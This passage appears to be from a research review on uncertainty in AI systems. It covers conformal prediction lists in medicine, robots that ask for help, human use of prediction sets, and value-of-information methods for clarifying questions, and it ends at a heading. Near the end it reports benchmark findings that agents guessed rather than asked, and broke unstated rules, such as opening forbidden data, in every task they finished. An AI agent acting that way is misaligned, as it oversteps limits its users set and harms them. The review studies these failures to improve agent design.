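A list can include a correct diagnosis that a single answer would miss. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) sorted patient records into Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism (a group of rarer disorders with similar symptoms) and healthy. When the program could return only one label, it correctly labelled 53 of the 513 records of atypical parkinsonism. When it returned conformal lists based on the same probabilities, the lists included the right label for 503. But the lists averaged 1.85 of the three possible labels, and a program can always score high on a category by putting it on nearly every list.

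In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the list of possible labels still contained the right one in 79.7% of the cases where the single best answer was wrong. Sometimes the list also suggests what to do next. For one breast cancer patient, both specific subtypes on the list were hormone-receptor positive but differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so a doctor who saw the list would know to order another HER2 test.

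### A robot that asks when its list is too long

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should act and when it should ask. In the leading example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The planner, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. If one step is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one.

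The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so a long description of the right step could score lower than a short description of a wrong one. The multiple-choice format avoids this problem because the choice is between the letters A to E.

If the person always picks correctly, the robot's plan is wrong only when the right step is missing from the list, so the robot's success rate equals the list's coverage rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They calibrated to a higher rate than they wanted in case the sample was unrepresentative. By their formula, being 99% sure of an 85% success rate requires calibrating to about 89%.

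Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each list has a 90% chance of containing the right option and the errors are independent, all three lists in a three-step task will contain their right options only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each task by the step where the model had the least confidence.

The researchers tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans. The table compares it with two other planners. One adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, which the researchers tuned so that its plans were as good as KnowNo's. The other never asks for help.

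| Planner | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Fixed total probability | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target and asked for help less often than the alternative, but it still asked in two-thirds of trials. The guarantee does not cover execution, and the robot failed to carry out some correct plans. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, 87% of KnowNo's plans were still correct, but it needed help 86% of the time. A poor model therefore leads to more interruptions for the user without producing more wrong plans.

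The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If they picked the wrong option in a tenth of the trials where the robot asked, the success rate could fall by up to 7 percentage points.

KnowNo's rule can also produce odd choices, because it depends on how many options pass the threshold, not on how likely the best one is. With a threshold of 0.20, the robot asks when the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 but acts when they are 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, even though it is less sure of the best option. The rule also ignores how long a question takes and how much harm a mistake does, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts as no worse than putting an apple in the wrong bin.

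Later work on prediction sets has added the harm. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the highest average loss an action could have, given only that the list contains the truth with probability 1 − α:

Worst average loss = L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in)

L_in is the action's largest loss if the truth is on the list, and L_out is its largest loss if the truth is not. Suppose a robot's 90% list of what a bowl is made of has one entry, plastic. The loss is 0 for heating a plastic bowl, 500 for heating a metal one, and 2 for asking, whatever the bowl is made of. A robot that considers only the list heats the bowl, because 0 is less than 2. By Wang and Dobriban's formula, heating could lose 0 + 0.1 × 500 = 50 on average, so the robot should ask even though its list has only one entry.

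Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, found that this method left too many dangerous errors when applied to medical images. The program can choose a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma, even when its list contains the true diagnosis. They added a penalty for harmful actions in cases the model considers likely to be severe. On chest X-rays, the share of abnormal cases for which the program recommended no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss by their scoring tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18, but stayed well below the 2.94 for always taking the safe action.

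Li and Yu also had the program withhold claims that its data could not support. It made no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, but they did not certify an error rate below 5%. Zero errors in 42 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Their own upper limit was higher, at 21.6%, because they were testing many possible policies at once.

### How people choose from a list

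A robot's owner knows which bowl they meant, but a doctor looking at a list of diagnoses may not know which is right, and then a longer list can make the decision worse. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes: an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If the skin patient's probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 are accurate, a program that gives only its best answer is right 45% of the time. When the program lists both diagnoses, the expert is right 75% of the time and the guesser 37.5%.

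Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 participants and three tasks: identifying objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. Participants got either no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed probabilities.

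People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed lists of three on all three tasks. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed lists. When the researchers lengthened the conformal lists for emotions from an average of 2.49 entries to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The lists made people faster on names, but on emotions people without help were fastest, though not significantly.

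Two details weaken the case these results make for lists. The gain was largest when the list had a single entry, so much of the benefit came from showing people when the model was confident enough to give one answer. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was also more accurate than the people who used its lists. On the emotion task, the model alone scored 67.2%, eight points higher than those people.

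Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a harder test with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Participants without help labelled 41% of images correctly. Accuracy rose to 63% with the model's best answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal lists, so most of the benefit came from seeing predictions in any form. The displays differed much more for particular kinds of image. Some images had distortions, such as blur or snow, that were absent from the calibration images.

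| Images | Best answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, lists averaging 8 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, lists averaging 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, lists averaging 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, the extra labels mostly hindered people. On hard images with distortions, the model's best answer was nearly always wrong, and the conformal lists helped because they were long enough to include the right label. But in the last row, people without help scored 52.2%, about the same as with a list of 91 labels. On hard ordinary images, accuracy fell from 74.2% with the shorter lists to 52.8% with lists that averaged about 51 labels. When people using conformal lists got an ordinary image wrong, the right label had been on their list 60% of the time.

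Designers also have to decide whether people may answer outside the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two designs in a study with 2,751 people and 16 categories of image. People were consistently more accurate when they had to choose from the list, even though a list sometimes omits the right answer. This is probably because people who are free to answer outside the list reject a right answer on it more often than they find one that is missing. If 95 lists in 100 contain the right answer, people who must choose from the list will get the other five wrong. Letting them answer outside it can correct at most those five errors, and it allows new errors in the 95 cases where the right answer was listed.

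That result may not carry over to experts. The participants had only the images that the model had. A doctor who has examined a patient may know something that rules out every diagnosis on the list, and a program that forces a choice from it would then turn a right answer into a wrong one. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites later work by Straitouri and co-authors that weighs this kind of harm against the gain in average accuracy.

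### Whether a list is enough to decide on

Hullman and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which is that a list does not tell people how to choose from it. For example, a doctor might get the list "eczema, ringworm". Steroid cream treats eczema but makes ringworm worse. Antifungal cream treats ringworm and does nothing for eczema. Suppose the losses are as follows:

| Treatment | Loss if eczema | Loss if ringworm |
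|---|---|---|
| Steroid | 0 | 10 |
| Antifungal | 4 | 0 |

If eczema has a probability of 75% and ringworm 25%, the average loss is 2.5 with the steroid and 3 with the antifungal, so the steroid is slightly better. If both have a probability of 50%, the average loss is 5 with the steroid and 2 with the antifungal, so the antifungal is better. A threshold of 0.20 produces the same list in both cases, so a doctor who sees only the list cannot tell which treatment is better on average.

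People fill this gap in different ways, so the same list can lead to different decisions. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who form their own opinion and check whether it is on the list, some who treat every entry as equally likely, and some who consider only the worst outcome. The stated rate also reflects only the information available to the model. For patients about whom the doctor has extra information, the list may contain the right diagnosis much more or less than 90% of the time.

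The best reply, which Hullman and colleagues discuss themselves, concerns cautious decision-makers. Kiyani and co-authors proved in 2025 that someone who knows only the list and wants the best outcome they can guarantee at a chosen rate should pick the action whose worst outcome on the list is least bad. In the example, that action is the antifungal, with a worst loss of 4 instead of 10, and the doctor can choose it without knowing the probabilities. Simeone shows that such a person can do as well with a list as with the full probabilities if the list is designed for the decision. An ordinary conformal list still supports a guarantee, but perhaps a weaker one. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to decisions that change the outcome, as a treatment does.

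This answers the criticism for someone who wants to limit the damage in most cases, but not for someone who wants the best average result over many patients. The cautious doctor uses the antifungal even when the steroid would do slightly better on average. A program could serve both doctors by printing the probabilities beside the options, so the criticism seems to apply more to hiding probabilities than to offering lists. Hullman and colleagues also see practical benefits that their theory leaves out. A list makes the alternatives concrete and may prompt people to look for more evidence when they would otherwise treat 75% as certain.

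### Answers for each reading

Each list so far has had at most one right answer, but an ambiguous question can have several. Suppose someone asks when a library opened, and the library has since moved to another building. Both opening dates are correct, so the program can give both: "The library opened in 1911. Its present building opened in 1968."

This list is much easier to use than a list of diagnoses because the person already knows what they meant, so they can act as the expert who always recognises the right entry. The same is true of the owner of the two bowls, so KnowNo's assumption of correct help is more reasonable for ambiguous instructions than it would be for medical images.

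To write such a reply, the program has to identify why its answers differ. If it samples ten answers and gets 1911 six times and 1968 four times, both dates may be right, with 1968 referring to the present building. A six-to-four split between 1911 and 1912 looks the same, but at least one of those dates must be wrong. A bare list of dates doesn't show whether they reflect doubt or answer different readings of the question, so each date needs its reading beside it, as in the complete answer "1911, or 1968 for the present building."

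Listing readings works best when there are few of them and each answer is short. A travel request with four unclear details and two readings of each has 16 combinations, which is too many itineraries to return. A question that settles one detail halves the number. Listing also works only for requests for information. An assistant can report two possible dates, but if a worker asks to move Thursday's review and there are two, it shouldn't move both and leave the worker to reverse the wrong one.

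### Keeping disagreement in the data

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer even when their meaning is clear. One task set by Cresswell and colleagues was to name the emotion in a comment, and they counted one label per comment as correct. But a sarcastic remark can reasonably strike one reader as annoyed and another as amused. If 55 of 100 readers choose "annoyed" and 45 choose "amused", a dataset that records only the majority label stores "annoyed", just as it would if 98 had chosen it.

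The choice of label affects what a model learns. For example, the Brier penalty is (q − a)², where q is the model's probability for "annoyed" and a is 1 if the label is "annoyed" and 0 otherwise. If the training data contain all 100 judgements, a is 1 for 55 of them and 0 for 45, and the average penalty is lowest at q = 55%. If the data contain only the majority label, a is always 1 and the penalty is lowest at q = 100%, so the model learns to be certain about a comment that readers disagreed on.

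The developer faces the same choice with conformal lists. If the developer calibrates them on majority labels, a 90% list contains the majority's answer 90% of the time, but it may leave out the answer that nearly half the readers gave. The developer could instead use the answer of one randomly chosen reader for each calibration case. The list would then contain a randomly chosen reader's answer 90% of the time, and comments that divide readers would tend to get longer lists.

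Keeping every judgement has drawbacks. Several people have to label each item, and small samples are noisy. With ten readers and a true split of 55 to 45, the less common reading, "amused", would win outright about a quarter of the time. Majority labels have the same problem, but a 6–4 count at least shows that the result was close. The shares also mix reasonable disagreement with carelessness, and counting votes can't separate the two. The counts don't show who disagreed, either. If a comment mocks a small group, its members may all find it insulting and still be outvoted.

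Preferences raise a similar problem when developers train a reward model to score answers. Suppose half of an assistant's users want short explanations and half want detailed ones, and they rate three styles out of 10:

| Style | Users who want short answers | Users who want detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Detailed | 2 | 10 | 6 |

A model that keeps only the averages always ranks the medium answer highest, though it is nobody's first choice. An assistant that offered both the short and the detailed version, or asked once which the user preferred, could give everyone a 10. The averages don't show this, because a short answer would also average 6 if every user rated it 6, and then asking would gain nothing. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, since a 50–50 split can mean either that people have strong and opposite preferences or that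 nobody cares.

A preference model can avoid this by predicting a range of scores for each answer, or separate scores for different users. The range shows where people disagree, and so where a clarifying question might be worthwhile. If the assistant can give only one answer, the developer still has to choose openly how to weigh these differences. Suppose 90% of users want short answers and 10% want detail, and the short style averages 9.2 while the medium style averages 7. Short answers have the higher average but score only 2 with the minority, so a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly served would choose medium. If the model stored only averages, the assistant would use the short style without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

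### When a number closes the question

Delacroix and colleagues dispute that numbers such as percentages, shares of votes and ranges of scores can describe the disagreement in cases of hermeneutic uncertainty, where a situation has several legitimate interpretations.

Delacroix (2026), in *In-Between Spaces*, develops the example of possible domestic abuse. A family doctor has two minutes left with a patient who has a small bruise and has mentioned her husband in passing. Writing this down might protect her, but it might also put her in danger or start a process that ends with the authorities taking her children into care. Delacroix argues that no further fact would settle what to write and that no probability is high enough to make the note safe. The doctor needs time to keep the question open, and perhaps a colleague to discuss it with.

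Delacroix argues that a number suits a gap in knowledge, such as whether a cough is bacterial, but that a number attached to a question of interpretation closes the question while looking like a measurement. The second part of the argument is that people use a measure of reliability to decide what they can safely ignore. This helps when they know the options and want the most likely one, but does harm when they have not yet worked out what to look at. For instance, an 80% probability of a muscle strain might be accurate and still draw the doctor's attention away from the remark about the husband.

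Delacroix and colleagues also worry about professional skill. People learn to notice such things partly by discussing doubts they can't yet explain, at case conferences or in the corridor after something has gone wrong. If software drafts the medical record and removes the hesitation, clinicians have one less reason to discuss it.

A supporter of decision theory could answer that the doctor has to write something or nothing, and that either choice implies some view of the probabilities and harms. That seems right but incomplete. Whether the patient is being abused is a factual question, and an estimate of the probability could be useful. But the estimate doesn't settle how to weigh her safety against her wish for privacy, and Delacroix and colleagues think methods that compute an answer to such conflicts cut short the discussion through which a profession develops its values. Their argument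 is therefore stronger against a system that shows only a number than against one that also leaves room for other concerns.

Listing the interpretations does not fully solve the problem either, because a user who sees three may assume there are only three. KnowNo partly addresses this by adding "an option not listed here". Delacroix and colleagues prefer prompts that widen the user's attention. In the abuse case, the system might suggest that the pattern of visits "warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and that the patient may need more time to talk. For a student's essay, it might mark which comments concern technical errors and which rest on a contested cultural interpretation, and add open questions.

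Delacroix and colleagues want professions, rather than software companies or individual users, to decide how systems express such doubts. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on when a prompt about possible abuse should appear and what it should say, and would revise both as they gained experience. In an interview about this work, Delacroix imagines a family doctor who flags an AI answer as dangerous because it left out important diagnostic tools. Other doctors would then discuss how the system should show that an answer is incomplete. Unlike a person using a settings menu, the group would change the categories of doubt that everyone sees.

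Delacroix and colleagues acknowledge that group review takes time, while organisations usually buy AI to save time. They reply that in medicine, teaching and law, spending this time is part of maintaining the profession's values, but a clinic with a waiting list may disagree. They also acknowledge that developers would need new kinds of system that learn from a group's revisions instead of one user's preferences, and that can compare different ways of expressing doubt.

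Another difficulty is that the software still needs a rule for when to show a prompt about family dynamics, since it has to appear for some patients and not for others. If it appears too often, doctors will ignore it, and if it appears too rarely, they may take its absence as reassurance. The profession can choose the rule, but it will face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases as any other screening program. The proposal is also untested, as Delacroix and colleagues offer only examples of what a profession might do. For primary care, Delacroix suggests acting through procurement, since health services can set conditions on the software they buy.

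## Deciding whether to ask a clarifying question

When a request has too many possible readings to answer them all, an assistant can ask about one detail instead. It has to decide which detail to ask about and whether asking is worth the user's time. A common method is to ask the question that would reduce uncertainty most, and to stop asking once uncertainty falls below a threshold. But an answer can greatly reduce uncertainty without changing what the assistant does.

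### Information gain and value of information

Suppose a worker asks an assistant to book a room for Friday's meeting. The meeting could be about any of the worker's four projects, and the assistant assigns each a probability of 25%. It also assigns a 10% probability that someone at the meeting uses a wheelchair. The best room is upstairs in a building without a lift. Booking it is worth 10 minutes of the worker's time if everyone can get there and −30 if someone can't. A smaller room on the ground floor is worth 5 minutes either way.

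If the assistant asks nothing, the upstairs room is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 on average, so it books that one. For any question it might ask, the value of information is:

Value of information = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − value of the best action now

If the assistant asks about wheelchairs, it books the upstairs room nine times out of ten and the ground-floor room otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. If it asks about the project, it books the upstairs room whatever the answer. The table compares each question's value with its information gain, the expected fall in entropy.

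| Question | Information gain | Value of acting after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which project is the meeting about? | 2 bits | 6 | 0 |
| Does anyone coming use a wheelchair? | 0.47 bits | 9.5 | 3.5 |

An assistant that picks the most informative question asks about the project, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If its rule is to stop asking when less than one bit remains, it then books the upstairs room, and at one meeting in ten someone can't get up the stairs.

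*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a well-known proof that the value of information, before subtracting any penalty for asking, is never negative as long as the same actions remain available, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The paper also shows that information gain is a special case of the same calculation, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the right reading. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore tries to learn what the user meant, whether or not knowing it improves the result.

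### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

The three-way rule for doing nothing, asking or acting needs a probability and a payoff for each outcome. Designers can set these in advance for a calendar program, but not for a chatbot, which gets requests about anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a program that has a language model estimate the probabilities and payoffs during the conversation. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which only the user knows the goal.

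One of their test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

1. The model writes five possible readings and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
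2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each reading. The average score, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under every reading, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score minus the cost of the messages is the value of asking.
4. If the best question is worth more than answering now, the program asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it answers.

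The user sets how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within those limits carry no penalty. Beyond them, the penalty rises with length, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit.

Suppose there are only two readings, the 1947 film at 70% and the remake at 30%. An answer about the right film scores 0.9 and one about the wrong film scores 0. Answering now has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Asking which film the user means has an expected score of 0.9 minus a penalty of, say, 0.1, or 0.80, so REVOIR asks. If the 1947 film had a probability of 90%, answering now would score 0.81 on average and asking would still score 0.80, so REVOIR would answer.

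This assumes that the first answer is final. In a chat, the user can usually correct a wrong answer by replying "no, the remake", which also clarifies what they meant. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely reading, which is 30% here. If having to write a correction also lowers the value by 0.1, answering now is worth 0.63 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.87. That is more than the 0.80 from asking, because the user writes a second message only 30% of the time rather than every time.

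An easy correction is a reason to act without asking only when the mistake itself does little harm. If a wrong first answer did harm worth 0.3, the value of acting would fall to 0.87 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.78, and asking would again be better. A wrong film title does almost no harm, but an email to the wrong client might do a lot.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with known interpretations, and used one language model both to play the user and to score the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In ReAct, a standard way of running an agent, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions and decides when to ask. In the rows for information gain and REVOIR, the assistant was limited to 200 words and the user to 100.

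| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Information gain minus cost | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.54 | 3.1 | 0.56 |

The scores are close together partly because there was little room to improve, since even an agent that had the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62. REVOIR's clearest advantage is in the fourth column. When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, while every other method that asked questions took up more of the user's time than when the first answer was final. On this model, ReAct did about as well as REVOIR when the first answer was final. On larger models,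 ReAct agents rarely asked questions and gave worse answers than REVOIR.

Saving the user's time takes more computing. At these word limits, REVOIR processed about 17,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

Unexpectedly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every method that asked questions when it answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, because it listed the actors from all versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise long answers, so this doesn't show that users would prefer the list. But it suggests that for short factual questions, giving an answer for each reading is a serious alternative to asking.

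### Results on household tasks

The other test, ADAPT, is closer to giving instructions to a household robot. In a text simulation with more than 230 objects, an agent has to prepare a meal for someone whose preferences it doesn't know, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. The benchmark's creators had already trained (fine-tuned) an agent to ask useful questions. REVOIR had no such training, but in one version its prompt included examples of other people's preferences. All the agents used Llama-3.1-70B.

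| Method | Preferences satisfied, known people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% | 37% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 66% | 66% | 0 |

"Known people" are those whose preferences appeared in the fine-tuning data or in the examples. With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned agent, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did this even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask along the way.

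The value-of-information rule is not much help if the program represents its uncertainty badly. The figures above come from a version of REVOIR that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but weighed a few complete sets of preferences against each other. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

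More reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to ask about gaps in a request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary ReAct agent at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions at every level above "low". The additional reasoning did not reliably improve its answers either. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models use the extra tokens to compose a better answer to the interpretation they have already chosen. This explanation fits the results but is hard to confirm from the models' behavior alone.

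### Simulated users and one-step lookahead

The user in these conversations was simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read some of the transcripts, and their verdicts on whether an answer was satisfactory matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the simulation suggests. In another check, the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well, even though its model of the user didn't include such replies.

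REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant is buying a train ticket and doesn't know which of two dates or which of two stations the user wants. The right ticket is worth +10, any other ticket is worth −10, buying nothing is worth 0, and each question subtracts 1. If the assistant guesses both details, it is right a quarter of the time, for an expected value of −5, so it is better to buy nothing. After one answer, it would be right half the time, for an expected value of 0, which is no better than buying nothing. An assistant that looks only one question ahead therefore never asks, although asking both questions would be worth 10 − 2 = 8.

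### When people ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, studied how people make the same choice. In their first experiment, 125 people read about situations such as a customer walking into a bar and asking "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four drinks or eight. In the story, the customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them.

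When there were eight drinks, people asked a clarifying question more often if the customer's preference was unclear. When there were four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they were more likely to list all the drinks instead.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose on average by taking their best action now instead of waiting until they know everything. It equals the value of perfect information. In their model, a partial list of the right kind is worth 1 and one of the wrong kind is worth 0. A full list is worth 1 minus a cost for its length, which they estimated from the data as 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four. They also estimated that people saw a 49% chance of choosing the wrong kind in the unclear stories and 17% in the others. The probability of asking is then

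1 / (1 + exp(−3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18))).

Putting these averages into the formula gives roughly the following.

| Drinks | Customer's preference | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Predicted rate of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Unclear | Full list | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight | Fairly clear | Likelier kind only | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four | Unclear | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four | Fairly clear | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |

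The last two rows are the same because a full list of four drinks is a short answer that suits every customer, so knowing the preference would save very little. The model predicted people's choices better than versions that left out uncertainty or the penalty for long answers. It didn't account for people's tendency to favour whichever kind of drink the story had mentioned last.

In the second experiment, 120 people responded to stories in which someone gives an instruction. In one, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In others, a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action.

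Asking rose by about 20 points when there was some uncertainty instead of none, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. Willingness to act fell by 26 points and then by another 8. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and compare the possible actions only if they do. However, the step from two cabinets to three is small, and the data are compatible with a change in asking of about 5 points in either direction. Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted the regret model only to the first experiment, so nobody has checked whether it predicts this levelling off.

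When a mistake would be more serious, people asked only 4 or 5 points more often. This surprisingly small increase suggests that human behaviour is a useful comparison for AI agents but not necessarily a standard to copy. The experiments did not vary the downsides of asking, such as looking incompetent in front of a manager.

### How often agents ask and what they gain

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps AI agents on long tasks. They deleted one or two important details from the instructions for tasks that agents could already do, at least partly, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows three of the five models they tested, all of which have since been overtaken by newer versions. The arrows run from the share of tasks solved without the tool to the share solved with it.

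| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Solved | Coding tasks: runs with a question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

The same model could ask clarifying questions most of the time on one kind of task and almost never on another. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely or never asked about code, and gained nothing on those tasks.

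Pu and colleagues also divide each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 gained the least per question of the five models, and they conclude that it asks too much. But this average can mislead, because a model that asks only its single best question will always look efficient. Whether a model should ask another question depends on how much that question would add.

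In another experiment, they told Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive, was available while doing other work, or was sitting beside it waiting for questions. Over 300 runs, it asked the busy executive 124 questions, and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With the available user, it asked 117 more questions and gained another 7.1 points, less than half as much per question. Whether the extra questions were worthwhile depends on how much the user minds interruptions, which the benchmark doesn't measure, but the agent did sensibly ask the busy executive fewer questions.

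*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models asked clarifying questions much less often. It tested five models on 48 tasks, each with full instructions and in six incomplete versions. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did, so the tendency to guess depends on the harness as well as the model.

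The agents in this study never got replies to their questions. To estimate what a reply would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and broke none of its rules.

| What the instructions left out | Success observed | Success estimated with replies |
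|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A rule, such as data the agent must not open | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates are generous, because they assume that the reply to any question would supply all the missing information. Even so, asking hardly helps when the instructions omit a rule. The agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the unstated rule in every one they finished. This result points to a limit of any method based on the value of information, though it may also seem harsh to mark an agent down for a rule that nobody told it. REVOIR assigns value to a question only if its guesses about the user's intent differ on the point. If none of its five guesses includes a ban on opening personal files, asking about one appears to be worth nothing.

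### Questions that users can answer

A relevant question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask about incomplete reports of software faults before a separate agent tried to fix them. The training rewarded questions about the kinds of detail that best predicted a successful fix, such as error messages. It also rewarded questions that a user could plausibly answer. For example, a user could plausibly respond to "Share the stack trace" but not to "What is the middleware execution order?"

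| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of faults, hardly more than with no questions. They attributed this to unanswerable questions filling the agent's context with useless material. The user was again a language model that could answer only from the complete report, and a real person might know more or less than the report contains.

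Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking anyone. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary, and 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project's own files. In their main example, checkout on a shopping site keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice.

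Asking the user "Should I try the payment again?" would not have helped, because the user had already said yes and didn't know about the charges. An assistant that weighs the value of information should therefore also consider checking the logs, which often takes less effort than asking. Current agents are poor at finding missing information themselves. The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models had to work out the missing requirements on their own.

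### When the agent doesn't know that it is unsure

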